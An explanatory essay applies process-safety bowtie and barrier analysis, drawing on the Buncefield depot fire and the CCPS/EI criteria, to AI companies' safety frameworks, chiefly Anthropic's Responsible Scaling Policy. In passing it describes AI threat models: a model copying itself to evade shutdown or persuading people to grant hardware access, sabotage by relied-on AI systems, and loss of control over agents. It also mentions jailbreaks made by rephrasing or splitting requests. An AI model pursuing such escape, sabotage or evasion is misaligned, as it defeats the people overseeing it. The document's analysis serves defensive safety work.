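# Classifying AI safety controls by function rather than counting them

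## Safety controls, barriers and the bowtie diagram

Oil, gas and chemical plants use many measures to guard against fires, explosions and toxic releases. A safety control, or safeguard, is any measure that people say reduces risk, whether or not it could stop an accident by itself. A barrier is a control that can by itself stop a threat from causing an accident, or limit the consequences afterwards. The automatic shut-off on a fuel tank is a barrier. Training the technician who maintains the shut-off is a useful control, but it isn't a barrier because it can't stop the flow of fuel by itself.

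Process safety, the branch of engineering that deals with these accidents, has a standard picture, the bowtie diagram, for showing what each control does. Two professional bodies, the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS) in the United States and the Energy Institute (EI) in London, set out the method in a joint book, *Bow Ties in Risk Management* (2018). Companies that build advanced AI have no such standard picture. They mostly publish lists of safeguards, often under the heading of "defence in depth", and leave readers to work out what each one would do if something went wrong.

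### A fuel tank that may overflow

In a bowtie diagram, the knot in the middle marks the loss of control. Lines fan out on each side, with the time before the loss on the left and the time after it on the right. Chambers, McCulloch and Li (2024), in *Visualising Risk Reduction*, drew one for a petrol tank 6 metres high and 60 metres across, which a pipeline fills at 300 cubic metres an hour. The site is fictitious, but they based the case largely on lessons from past accidents.

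The diagram starts from the hazard, the material or activity that could cause harm, which in this example is petrol in a large storage tank. The hazard is present during normal operation because the site exists to store petrol. The knot of the bowtie is the top event, when the operator loses control of the hazard. In this example, the top event is the tank overfilling. Nobody has been harmed at that point, and it is possible that nobody will be.

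The threats, at the far left, are the causes that could each lead to the top event if nothing stopped them. Chambers and colleagues list four: a delivery too large for the space left in the tank, a delivery to the wrong tank, a failed isolation valve, and a failure to stop the pipeline in time. They considered a fifth, the arrival of the wrong product, but dropped it as unlikely. The consequences are at the far right. Petrol that ignites at once could kill up to two people. If a large cloud of vapour forms and ignites later, the explosion could kill up to 50. Petrol that never ignites can still soak into the ground and reach rivers or aquifers.

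Prevention barriers sit on the lines between the threats and the knot. One is an alarm from the automatic tank gauge, which measures the fuel level, together with an operator who responds to the alarm. Another is the high-level trip, a separate device that shuts off the flow into the tank when the fuel rises too far, even if no one is watching. Mitigation barriers sit between the knot and the consequences. A bund, a retaining wall around the tank, holds the spilled petrol. Further containment keeps any petrol that escapes the bund on site, and firefighting systems and emergency crews limit the remaining harm.

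Two more parts of the diagram attach to the barriers rather than to the main lines. A degradation factor (called an escalation factor in older texts) is a condition that weakens or disables a barrier. For instance, the sensor in the tank gauge may wear out or drift out of calibration. A degradation control, such as regular inspection or scheduled recalibration, counters that condition. Recalibration helps contain the petrol only indirectly, by maintaining an alarm that might hold it back.

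Engineers can also quantify the lines. In this example, an oversized delivery arrives once a year. When needed, the gauge alarm and its operator fail 30% of the time, and the high-level trip fails 1% of the time. If the two fail independently, this threat causes an overfill 1 × 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.003 times a year, or about once in 330 years. All four threats together cause an overfill about once in 130 years, compared with nearly three a year without barriers.

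The table behind these figures lists five prevention measures. For an oversized delivery, three of them have a failure probability of 1, so the calculation gives them no credit: working out the free space beforehand, the operator's own watch on the level, and setting the route to the correct tank. All the protection in the calculation therefore comes from the other two, although a simple count would include all five. The paper is slightly inconsistent on this point, because an event tree elsewhere in it gives some credit to the free-space calculation.

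A real tank overflowed in much this way at the Buncefield oil depot in Hertfordshire, England, on 11 December 2005. The Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, the official account by the two British regulators responsible, describes the sequence. Tank 912 had been taking in unleaded petrol since the previous evening. At 03:05 its gauge stuck, so the control room screen showed a constant level while the fuel kept rising. The gauge's three alarms all relied on that reading, so none sounded. A separate high-level switch should have sounded a final alarm and closed the pipeline valves, but it was inoperable. By 05:37 petrol was spilling from the vents in the roof.

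The barriers on the right-hand side of the bowtie also failed. More than 250,000 litres of fuel had escaped by the time someone pressed the fire alarm button at 06:01. The button started the firewater pump, and a spark from the pump probably set off the explosion. The bund leaked, the drains and catchment areas beyond it failed, and fuel and firefighting liquids entered the groundwater. The fire burned for five days, and the accident injured more than 40 people but killed none. Tank 912 had four alarms and an automatic shut-off to prevent overfilling, but they all relied on two instruments, neither of which was working that night.

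### Where barrier thinking came from

Chambers and colleagues trace the bowtie back to William Haddon, who in 1973 described general strategies for controlling harmful flows of energy. In this view, an accident happens when energy reaches something it can damage, and a barrier is whatever stands between them. The idea soon included more than physical barriers. *Barriers Involved in the Safety Management Systems* (Qiao, Huang and colleagues, 2022) credits Taylor with the first definition of a safety barrier: "equipment, constructions, or rules that can stop the development of an accident". This definition includes rules, but they must be able to stop an accident from developing, just as equipment must.

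Nobody is sure who drew the first bowtie diagram. The earliest mention CCPS and EI could identify is in the chemical company ICI's course notes for a 1979 lecture at the University of Queensland. Shell was the first major company to use the diagram routinely, and many others were using it by the end of the 1990s. Regulators also took up the approach. Norway's petroleum safety authority, for example, audits companies on how they manage their barriers.

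The Swiss cheese model is a looser but far more famous picture of the same idea. The psychologist James Reason compared the defences of a complex system to slices of Swiss cheese, where each slice is a barrier and its holes are unintended weaknesses. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* describes the holes as opening and closing at random, with harm following when they all happen to line up. The image spread so widely that the safety expert Ron Westrum told a US government committee in 2000 about a conference at which six speakers in a row had shown it. It explains well why serious accidents are rare and why they usually involve several failures at once, but it does not show which barrier guards against which threat. In the tank example, checking the route helps prevent a delivery to the wrong tank but not a delivery that is too large. A bowtie gives each threat its own line, which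 CCPS and EI count as its advantage over the Swiss cheese model.

Both pictures illustrate a strategy called "defence in depth". The term was used in the military before nuclear engineers gave it its best-known modern form. In a 1996 report, the nuclear safety group of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) described "layers of overlapping provisions", so that if one fails, another compensates for the failure or corrects it before anyone comes to harm. A 2024 IAEA report in the same series calls defence in depth a fundamental principle for every type of nuclear installation. Under the 1996 definition, a second layer adds depth only if it can make up for the failure of the first.

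### Safeguards for AI models

AI developers have borrowed both the term "defence in depth" and the Swiss cheese model. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review to which more than 100 experts contributed, defines defence in depth as multiple independent and overlapping layers and illustrates it with a Swiss cheese diagram. It gives the example of infectious disease, where vaccines, masks and hand-washing together cut the risk substantially although none is fully effective.

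Many of the companies' promises about such layers appear in a frontier safety framework, which is a company's published policy for assessing and managing severe risks from its most capable AI models. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025. The safeguards in use, in these policies and outside them, are mainly of seven kinds:

- Refusal training adjusts the model itself so that it declines harmful requests, including requests that a user has disguised.
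- Input and output classifiers are separate filters that screen what users send to the model and what the model produces.
- Usage monitoring looks through users' activity for signs of misuse, so that the company can close accounts.
- Access limits restrict who may use a model or some of its abilities, for example to customers whom the company has vetted.
- Sandboxes confine an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with little supervision, so that it cannot act freely on the internet or on other computers.
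- Pre-release evaluations test a model for dangerous abilities before the company offers it to the public.
- Incident response is the set of steps that a company has prepared for the time after something has gone wrong.

Any of these can fail. Bengio and colleagues note that users can sometimes get harmful material out of a model by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps, and they give this as their reason for combining safeguards.

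A few researchers have drawn bowties for AI. In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) sketch one in which the top event is a model copying itself during or just after training. The threats include a model having access to spare hardware or persuading people to give it access. The barriers on the left include air gapping (keeping the computers off any outside network) and requiring several people to approve access. The consequences include copies that evade shutdown, and the barriers on the right include physical access controls, automated detection of copies and incident response plans. For *The Perils of Agency* (2026), interviewers had developers of AI agents fill in a bowtie, cause by cause, for a risk they had tried to reduce.

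The bowtie diagram's structure is easy to apply to AI, but filling it in is harder. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) gives an example in which the central event is people losing effective control over a powerful AI agent. It lists three preventive barriers: limits on the agent's computing power, red teaming (deliberate attacks on one's own system to find its weaknesses) and interpretability tools, which let researchers examine a model's internal workings. A limit on computing power restrains the agent directly, while the other two give people information that they then have to act on.

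### Ten safeguards, eight alarms

Older industries know the difference between controls that work on their own and controls that need someone to respond. Shell's *Retail Fuel Delivery Bowtie* (2021), drawn for the filling of underground tanks at petrol stations, includes an overfill prevention valve, which stops the flow, and a siren with a strobe light, which only alerts a person to shut it off. Nuclear sites have a similar problem with intruders. Gregoire, in *The application of Defence in Depth in nuclear security*, points out that the successive layers of a site's physical protection are not independent, because they all serve to detect or delay an intruder and so need a response. If guards don't respond, extra layers can only delay the intruder for longer.

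Suppose two companies each publish a list of ten safeguards for an AI system. Every safeguard on the first list can prevent or limit an accident on its own, by refusing a request, blocking an answer, confining an agent, automatically cutting off an account, or containing the damage afterwards. On the second list, two safeguards can do this, the refusal training and one classifier that blocks. The other eight only flag odd patterns of use, record what agents do, or send warnings to a shared inbox.

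Both companies' lists are equally long, and both can be labelled "defence in depth". But in the second system, once a harmful request gets past the model and the classifier, only eight warnings remain. What happens next depends on whether anyone reads them, how quickly that person decides, and what they have the power to switch off. Comparing the two systems therefore means checking what each entry does on the path to an accident, whether it works alone, what it shares with the other entries, and what condition it is in today.

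## What counts as a barrier and what function it serves

Since 2002, Norway's petroleum regulations have required companies to know which barriers they have and what each one is for. At first, neither the regulations nor the regulator clearly defined a barrier. Specialists disagreed, companies had trouble working out how to comply, and the regulator had trouble managing the rule. In *Safety barriers*, Sklet (2006) searched the literature of several industries and found no common definition. He proposed one, along with a small set of terms for the parts of a barrier. The 2018 book by CCPS and EI is stricter about what may appear on a diagram.

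### Functions, systems and elements

Sklet defines a barrier function as the task of preventing, controlling or mitigating an undesired event, and recommends writing it as a verb and a noun, such as "close flow" or "stop engine". A barrier system is whatever performs the task, which can be one device, one person's action, or a mixture of equipment, software and people. A barrier element is a part of the system that can't perform the task by itself.

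The high-level trip on the petrol tank has the function "stop inflow". It consists of a level sensor, a controller that compares the reading with a limit, and a valve. Each of these is an element, and if any one is missing, the petrol keeps flowing in. Some systems have spare elements. A gas detection system, for example, may have several detectors and need only two to respond, so it can lose one and still work.

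Many useful measures perform no barrier function in this sense. Sklet requires a barrier function to have a "direct and significant effect" on whether the event happens or how bad it is. He calls anything whose effect is at most indirect a "risk influencing factor", such as testing the gas detectors or the competence of the person who double-checks a repair.

Preventing a hazardous event means making it less likely. Controlling it means limiting how far it spreads or how long it lasts, so that it doesn't escalate. Mitigating it means reducing its effects. Sklet gives the example of an accident in which a badly assembled pipe joint leaks, the leak catches fire and the fire kills people. A leak test before start-up can catch the bad joint. If the joint leaks anyway, a process shutdown limits the size of the leak, a deluge system puts out the fire, and escape routes get people away. The verb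 "control" is much narrower here than the noun in "safety control", which covers any measure. In a bowtie diagram with the leak at its centre, the shutdown is on the right-hand side with the other mitigation barriers.

### One wall, two functions

Whether a barrier prevents or mitigates depends on which event the analyst chooses. Sklet gives the example of a shutdown system that protects equipment from excess pressure. If the event is a release of oil or gas, the system is preventive, because it acts before anything escapes. If the event is the excess pressure itself, the same system controls it, because it acts afterwards.

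*Barrier types*, a guide from Wolters Kluwer, which sells bowtie software, gives the example of a wall that might prevent one incident and mitigate another. A concrete wall between a fuel tank and a road serves as prevention if it stops a lorry that leaves the road from hitting the tank. If the tank catches fire, the same wall serves as mitigation by shielding traffic from the heat. The wall is the same kind of system in both cases, but its function depends on the accident as well as the wall.

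The label "preventive" therefore means little unless the analyst names the event. An analyst can also make a set of barriers look more preventive by choosing a later top event. The bund around the petrol tank mitigates an overfill, but an analyst who chose "petrol reaches the river" as the top event could list the same bund as prevention. This change makes no one safer, so two lists are comparable only if they use the same top event.

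### Effective, independent and auditable

CCPS and EI admit a control to the main lines of a bowtie only if it passes three tests.

To count as **effective**, a prevention barrier must be able to stop the threat completely on its own. The CCPS glossary allows a mitigation barrier to reduce a consequence without eliminating it. Manton, Johnson and colleagues (2017), in *Standardisation of Bow Tie Methodology and Terminology via a CCPS/EI Book*, explain that an effective barrier is "big enough", "strong enough" and "fast enough". They also describe a borderline case, a water curtain that sprays down escaping ammonia. It might cover only half of the possible wind directions and cut the effects by only 70%, but a team might still include it as a mitigation barrier because it matters.

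The word "completely" in the effectiveness test refers to what a barrier does when it works as designed, so a barrier that often fails can still pass. The gauge alarm on the petrol tank, together with its operator, fails 30% of the time, but it counts as a barrier because it stops the overfill when it works. Sklet distinguishes functionality, which is what the barrier achieves when it operates, from reliability, which is the chance that it operates when needed. A shutdown valve that always closes but leaks a little when shut is perfectly reliable but only partly effective.

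Two barriers on the same path must be **independent**, meaning they have no significant failure in common. Norway's petroleum regulator, now called Havtil, similarly requires that no single fault or incident can impair several important barriers at once. The three gauge alarms at Buncefield were not independent because they all took their reading from one gauge. A barrier must also be independent of the threat it guards against, so an alarm that runs only on mains electricity is not a barrier against a power cut.

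A barrier must be **auditable**, meaning that someone can check whether it works against a performance standard, a measurable statement of what the equipment, person or procedure has to achieve. For the tank's trip, the standard might be "the inlet valve closes within 30 seconds of the fuel reaching the limit". "Operators remain vigilant" would not qualify, because no test could show it to be false.

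### Five types of barrier

CCPS and EI also classify barriers by how much they depend on hardware versus people. The types differ in who or what performs the three steps of an active barrier: detecting the problem, deciding on a response and carrying it out. The examples below come from Manton and colleagues.

| Barrier type | Detects | Decides | Acts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive hardware | No step needed | No step needed | No step needed | Bund, blast wall |
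| Continuous hardware | No step needed | No step needed | Equipment, all the time | Ventilation |
| Active hardware | Equipment | Equipment | Equipment | Pressure sensor, controller and shutdown valve |
| Active hardware and human | Equipment | Person | Person or equipment | Gas alarm and a decision to evacuate |
| Active human | Person | Person | Person, using equipment | Operator who finds a leak on a round and shuts a valve |

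A passive barrier such as a wall, or a continuous one such as a fan, doesn't need the early steps because its designer already foresaw the threat and decided how to counter it.

According to Manton and colleagues, passive hardware is usually the strongest type of barrier, followed by active hardware, barriers with some human involvement, and barriers that people carry out entirely. The bund at Buncefield was passive, but it failed because burning petrol melted the sealant between its concrete sections and around the pipes passing through it.

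The classification also shows which paths rely on a single type of barrier. If a diagram labels three barriers on a path "active human", all three need an alert operator, and a badly staffed night shift could weaken them all. Wolters Kluwer recommends a mixture because different types are less likely to fail from the same cause, and one can make up for the weaknesses of another.

### How aviation and oil regulators differ

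The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Evaluating controls using function, type and criticality* divides functions differently, into elimination, prevention, reduction and mitigation. Elimination removes the threat. Prevention stops an existing threat from developing into the top event. Reduction makes the top event less likely to lead to harm, and mitigation makes the harm less severe.

The UK Civil Aviation Authority's guidance explains prevention and recovery controls with the example of a car on a busy motorway, where the top event is losing control of the car. In its *Prevention controls*, regular tyre inspections eliminate the threat of a blow-out, and if a tyre bursts anyway, the driver can steer into the skid to keep control. *Recovery controls* covers what happens after control is lost. Anti-lock brakes help keep the skidding car from affecting other road users, and an airbag makes a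 fatal injury less likely.

Elimination and prevention belong on the left of a bowtie, and reduction and mitigation on the right. Reduction is close to what Sklet means by "control". Elimination is harder to place, because a line on a CCPS and EI diagram begins with a threat that already exists. *Principles for barrier management in the petroleum industry* (2017), from Norway's regulator, the PSA, separates "safe and robust solutions", which keep normal operation from going wrong, from barriers, which act once something has gone wrong. By that rule, steering into the skid would be a barrier, but the tyre inspection would be a sensible precaution instead.

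The aviation authority is also more willing to include weak controls. It advises analysts to draw every control that people generally consider to be in place, even if it is very ineffective, and to mark its quality with a colour. CCPS and EI would leave many of these off the main lines. Drawing weak controls shows managers where improvement is needed and makes those controls harder to forget. But it also makes diagrams longer, and a reader who only counts the boxes will overestimate the protection.

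Even within the oil industry the lists don't match. The International Association of Oil & Gas Producers (IOGP), in *Standardization of barrier definitions* (2016), gives detection systems their own category of hardware barrier, though a gas detector stops nothing by itself. It also lists the permit to work, a written authorisation for a dangerous job, both as a human barrier and as one of the management processes that support barriers. *Safety barriers in the chemical process industries* (Yuan, Yang and colleagues, 2022) reviews the literature and proposes another classification. A reader who compares two companies' lists of barriers therefore needs to know which rules each company followed.

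### Why training is a degradation control

CCPS and EI keep training, audits and maintenance off the main lines of a bowtie because none of them can come between a threat and the top event. Teams that draw bowties tend to want everything on them, including these activities, and CCPS and EI don't dispute that the activities matter.

When a chemical reaction gives off heat and could run away, an operator can intervene to stop it. The operator's competence makes a correct and timely intervention more likely, but competence alone can't stop the reaction. CCPS and EI therefore treat competence as a degradation control attached to the barrier, which is the operator's intervention. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Escalation factor controls* treats driver training the same way in the motorway example. The driver may not know how to respond to a blow-out, which weakens the prevention control, and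 advanced driver training addresses that weakness.

An audit prevents a spill even less directly. It may reveal that nobody has tested the tank's high-level trip for a year, and the site can then test and repair it. The repaired trip is what stops the petrol. If nobody reads the audit report, the tank is no better protected than before.

Maintenance usually keeps a barrier working, but careless maintenance can disable one. Manton and colleagues describe how this happened at Buncefield, where staff took the tank's overfill switch out of service for maintenance a few months before the accident and didn't return it to service correctly. The switch was in effect set to respond to a low fuel level instead of a very high one. Counting the switch and its maintenance as separate safeguards would have suggested two layers of protection when there were none.

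The sources don't fully agree on whether inspection is a barrier. Sklet's diagram includes inspection for corrosion among the barriers against a leak, while CCPS and EI say inspection programmes are not barriers in themselves. The two positions are easier to reconcile if we consider what is being inspected and what happens next. Corrosion can itself be a threat, so if an inspector finds a thin pipe and the crew replaces it before it bursts, the inspection and replacement together interrupt the path to the leak. Inspecting a shutdown valve helps keep another barrier in order, which makes it a degradation control, but an inspection serves either function only if someone acts on the findings.

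CCPS and EI apply similar reasoning to human error. Many diagrams show it as a threat, with "procedures" and "training" as the barriers against it. In their presentation of the book, the project team suggest asking instead which barrier or degradation control the error would defeat. If a delivery is overfilling a petrol tank, the delivery is the threat, and an operator who ignores the alarm has disabled one of the barriers against it. Showing the error this way leads to specific remedies. Operators may fail to respond because they didn't see the alarm, didn't know what to do, or weren't physically or mentally fit to do it, and training helps with only some of these.

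### Why a shutdown valve is only part of a barrier

A shutdown valve is only part of a barrier, although it seems a much better candidate than training because it can physically stop a flow. The complete barrier consists of the valve, a pressure sensor that detects the problem, and a controller that signals the valve to close. Similarly, a fire pump can limit a fire on an offshore platform only if something detects the fire, someone starts the deluge system, and the water travels from the sea through pumps and pipes to working nozzles.

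Listing the valve alone credits the site with protection that may not exist, while listing every part separately counts one barrier as several. In *Current State of Bow Tie Risk Assessment Method*, Krishna, McGrath and colleagues describe a system that shuts down a plant when flammable gas escapes. A careless diagram shows gas detection, the operator's assessment and the emergency shutdown as three barriers. Krishna and colleagues count them as one, because the gas keeps flowing if any of the three fails.

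### A drilling diagram with 52 "barriers"

At a process safety conference in 2018, Martin Johnson of BP and three co-authors presented the CCPS and EI book and gave an example of a bowtie drawn without such rules. A drilling contractor had made the diagram for well control, the work of keeping oil and gas from escaping up a well. It had 20 prevention "barriers" and 32 mitigation "barriers". They deliberately reproduced the diagram at an unreadable size.

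The contractor had included everything connected with the top event. The book's project team thought all 52 items were probably important, but that most were degradation controls supporting a small number of real barriers. The team worried most that managers and crews who see so many barriers may conclude that an accident can't happen. This is the judgement of experienced practitioners, and the paper includes no survey of what the contractor's staff believed or how they behaved.

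After applying the three tests, CCPS and EI typically find between one and five barriers on each threat path. One of their examples, a path from excess pressure to a leak, has four barriers, or five if the process control system and the alarm use separate instruments and so count as independent. These ranges are rules of thumb from people who draw bowtie diagrams professionally, and they vary between accounts. Manton and colleagues give two to five for each path, and the summary of the 2018 paper gives one to three, with an absolute maximum of five, for the mitigation side.

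The total of 52 can't be compared directly with the limit of five, because the total covers a whole diagram and the limit applies to one path. A bowtie with six threats and four barriers against each could properly show 24 prevention barriers, but only a few of them would stand in the way of any one accident, which the total doesn't show.

In *Cybersecurity Barriers and Performance Requirements*, Øien, Jaatun and Thieme (2025) sorted the requirements in two parts of an international standard for protecting industrial control systems against cyberattack. They judged that 34 of the 87 requirements in one part (39%) and 28 of the 51 in the other (55%) related to barriers. The rest concerned normal operation or factors that influence how well a barrier performs. For malware, they classed checking that a component is clean before installing it as normal operation, software that detects malware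 and stops it from running as a barrier, and testing that software before installing it as an influence on the barrier's performance. They used the Norwegian definition of a barrier, which is looser than that of CCPS and EI, and might have counted fewer requirements under a stricter one.

Counting controls can mislead even when every listed control is sound. The UK Civil Aviation Authority points out that some controls work in parallel. A driver's visual check, a tyre pressure sensor and a garage inspection can each catch an unsafe tyre, but perhaps only one of them would detect a given defect. In a bowtie diagram, all three appear in a row, as if a defect had to get past each in turn.

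### Why CCPS and EI don't score barriers

CCPS and EI advise against scoring each barrier, adding up the scores and setting a pass level, even once a path has only three or four barriers on it. They give several reasons, and report that some companies tried this and gave it up.

One difficulty in scoring an active barrier is that it has several elements, and the scorers must decide which to include, how much weight to give each, and how many points to deduct when one is in poor condition. Suppose they give the sensor, the controller and the valve equal weight, and the valve has rusted open. The sensor and the controller earn full marks, so the barrier scores 67% even though it can't stop anything.

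A scoring system also takes a lot of time to develop and apply, and people can game it. If a unit falls just short of the pass level, its manager has a reason to argue about the weights, because that is easier than repairing a faulty valve.

Manton and colleagues add that a single number has to combine the barrier's strength as designed, its importance on the path and its present condition, which are usually too complex to combine well. The decision to keep a plant running also depends on factors such as legal requirements, the availability of spare parts and staff, and repair time. CCPS and EI prefer a simple colour for each barrier's condition, so that the meeting moves on to what to do about barriers in poor condition. They don't name the companies that abandoned scoring or publish their results, so this part of the case rests on CCPS and EI's own experience.

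Manton and colleagues do not object to every number. They accept the probability of failure on demand, the chance that a barrier fails when it is needed, as one way to express its reliability. The petrol tank's 0.3 and 0.01 are such probabilities, and test records can show whether they were about right. No test could prove a score of seven out of ten wrong, because the score doesn't predict anything.

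### Sorting any control

The rules so far reduce to a procedure that a reader can apply to one control at a time.

1. Choose one path. Write down the hazard, the top event, and either one threat or one consequence.
2. Write the control's function as a verb and a noun, such as "stop inflow" or "hold spill".
3. Suppose that every other barrier on the path has failed and that this control works as designed. Would it stop the threat or, after the top event, greatly reduce the harm? If so, go to step 5.
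4. If it wouldn't, find out why. If the control is one element of a larger system, group the elements together and take the whole system back to step 3. If it keeps some barrier in working order, attach it to that barrier as a degradation control. Otherwise leave it off this path.
5. Look for a single fault that would disable this barrier together with another one on the path. If there is one, count the two as one barrier. If the threat itself would disable the barrier, give it no credit here.
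6. Find the performance standard and the test that checks it. If either is missing, give no credit until someone supplies it.
7. Record the barrier as prevention if it acts before the top event and as mitigation if it acts afterwards, and note its type. Then start again for the next path, where the answers may be different.

For an oversized petrol delivery, the high-level trip passes if it has its own sensor and is tested regularly. Its valve fails step 3 on its own, and step 4 groups it with the sensor and the controller. The technician's training counts as a degradation control for the trip. The bund gets no credit on the path to the overfill because it does nothing to stop it, but it passes on the path from the overfill to polluted groundwater.

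Some controls will still be hard to classify. Øien and colleagues found that a definition was not enough to separate barriers from other measures, and that sorting them required people who understood the measures. Step 3 in particular requires predicting what a control would do alone, and two competent engineers may predict differently. If they write down the path they followed and the reason for each answer, a third engineer can at least see where they disagree.

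## How AI safety frameworks list and grade their controls

AI companies describe their safeguards in frontier safety frameworks, regular risk reports and documents for regulators. Outside groups sort, count or grade what the companies publish. To compare these documents and reviews with barrier practice, a reader needs to know whether the authors link each control to a particular path to an accident and state what it does on that path, and whether anyone has to show that two controls on the same path are independent.

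### Anthropic's table of thresholds

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its first framework in September 2023 and has revised it eight times. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, centres on a table with three columns. The left column describes a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a model could contribute to a catastrophe. The middle one gives Anthropic's own plans for such a model, and the right one gives what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do.

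There are four thresholds. One covers AI that could help people with a basic technical background make known chemical and biological weapons, and another covers AI that could replace the scarce experts needed to design new ones. The third covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that could carry out sabotage. The fourth covers AI that automates research, especially AI research.

For known weapons, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve what it calls ASL-3 protections (ASL stands for AI Safety Level). These include classifiers, access controls for trusted users who are exempt from the classifiers, red teaming, payments to outsiders who find ways past the safeguards, intelligence about attackers, and security controls. Anthropic lists them in the same row as the threat they are meant to counter, which is more informative than a bare list. But it doesn't order them within the row,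 or separate the controls that can stop a request from those that check whether the stopping still works. It does say that the red teaming, payments and intelligence are meant to keep assessing the threat from jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards), which is the function of a degradation control.

To meet the standard in the right-hand column, a developer needs a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams won't become much more likely to cause a catastrophe, whether by using the model or by stealing its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Anthropic expects this to require restrictions on what the model does "and/or" ways to quickly detect and act on violations. The second option includes detection, action and speed, so it nearly describes a complete active barrier. Because of the "and/or", a developer could rely on that option alone.

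The industry column lists four suggested measures against sabotage, to be used in some combination. Compartmentalisation, restriction and code review, which count as one measure, clearly limit a model's opportunities to do damage. Monitoring or restricting the model's behaviour may or may not stop sabotage, depending on which the company chooses. The other two are evidence that the model can't carry out sabotage unnoticed and evidence that it isn't inclined to. Neither would block a model that tried, but both support a claim that the hazard is small. A bowtie diagram would have no box for them on its main lines.

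Anthropic doesn't ask anyone to show that two controls are independent. Its policy uses "independent" to mean that reviewers, auditors and standards bodies have no stake in the result. A framework could have excellent independent reviewers and still rely on two safeguards that fail together.

### From required lists to risk reports

Earlier versions of the policy defined each safety level by a list of required controls. Anthropic's plans of October 2024, which it keeps on its policy page and described as non-binding, had four layers of "defense-in-depth" against misuse: access controls, real-time classifiers, slower classifiers that examine conversations afterwards, and a rapid response to newly found jailbreaks. The layers were ordered, with each meant to catch misuse that got past the ones before it.

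For future, more capable models, Anthropic now considers a specific list of controls "overly rigid". It prefers to set out what a developer should be able to argue about the risk and which kinds of attacker the argument should cover. Unlike a list entry, an argument can explain how a safeguard interrupts an accident, but it is harder for an outsider to mark as done or not done.

The arguments appear in Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. For each threat model, meaning a specific way a model might cause harm, the report has to estimate the risk that remains with the safeguards in place. It also has to describe the safeguards under the headings of security, deployment and alignment, and discuss how effective they are. These requirements cover paths and, to some extent, effectiveness, but not independence.

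Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) goes further than the policy requires. It divides its analysis of misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend, into claims and then into specific pathways. A long appendix on the company's internal use of its models separates "asynchronous monitoring", which examines activity after the event, from "blocking interventions". The blocking part covers the security of model weights, sandboxes, reviews of proposed code changes, and classifiers that can stop an action. This is a classification by function that a process safety engineer would recognise, and Anthropic had made the same distinction in an earlier risk assessment.

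A control can exist without covering every path. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reported, based on the August document, that the classifiers against biological weapons had been off for 11 months of exchanges with contractors. The policy's table lists classifiers as a single entry and doesn't show which routes to the model they guard. A bowtie diagram would have made the gap obvious if someone had thought to draw a separate line for contractors.

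The same report raised Anthropic's rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", according to Constantin. The scale uses words instead of numbers, so readers can't tell how large the increase was.

Frameworks set numbers for thresholds more often than for safeguards, and the numbers don't settle every case. AI can meet Anthropic's automated-research threshold by doubling the pace of AI progress. If more computing power and better methods would normally give a ninefold gain in a year, the doubled pace would give two years' progress in one, an 81-fold gain. The non-profit evaluator METR reviewed part of the August report in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) and judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by 15 July. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) gives METR's figure, calculated from the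 private version, as a factor of 1.97. Most of the researchers concerned at both organisations still leaned towards "not yet". On 10 November Anthropic stated in a filing for investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expects from future models. A whole row of controls in the table depends on this judgement.

### The promise to pause

A company can also control a dangerous model by not training it or not releasing it. This resembles what the UK Civil Aviation Authority calls elimination, since a model that nobody has built can't be misused. A pre-release evaluation is only the detection step of such a control, because someone still has to decide that the result is bad enough and then hold the model back.

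Until 2026, Anthropic's policy included a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless the company's safeguards would keep the risk below acceptable levels (*Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2*, 2025). The commitment didn't depend on what other companies did.

Version 3.0, which Anthropic (2026) announced on 24 February, separated the company's own plans from its recommendations for the industry. Anthropic wrote that it couldn't commit to following the recommendations on its own because of a collective action problem. If a careful developer stopped while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation has not yet arisen.

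The new commitments to delay depend on competitors' capabilities and safeguards. They apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those past the automated-research threshold. If Anthropic has such a model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained or no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a similar argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. If a competitor introduces a better safeguard at a reasonable cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but won't necessarily delay. The company clarified in version 3.1 that it remains free to pause in any other circumstances.

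The change mainly affects the decision step. An evaluation may reveal the same danger as before, but whether the policy then requires a delay depends on what Anthropic knows about its rivals. Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to tell whether one of its scenarios applies, and will have to use its judgement.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly set of grades for AI companies, urged Anthropic to reverse the change. It found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped pledges to pause. The research organisation GovAI was more sympathetic. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, it preferred honesty about constraints to commitments that nobody would follow in practice, but worried that other companies would treat the update as an excuse. Both positions seem reasonable. A promise that a company would break under pressure does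 not work as a barrier, so removing it makes the diagram more accurate but does not make anyone safer.

A company can still pause model releases without having promised to. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026). An auditor could have credited a binding rule to this effect in advance, but can record a voluntary pause only after it happens.

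### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the EU Code

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework remains the basis for how the company manages the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond the law. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI added a Frontier Governance Framework (OpenAI, 2026), which applies the relevant parts of the Preparedness Framework to legal requirements in California and the European Union. The new framework covers cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It also covers activities such as security management and incident response.

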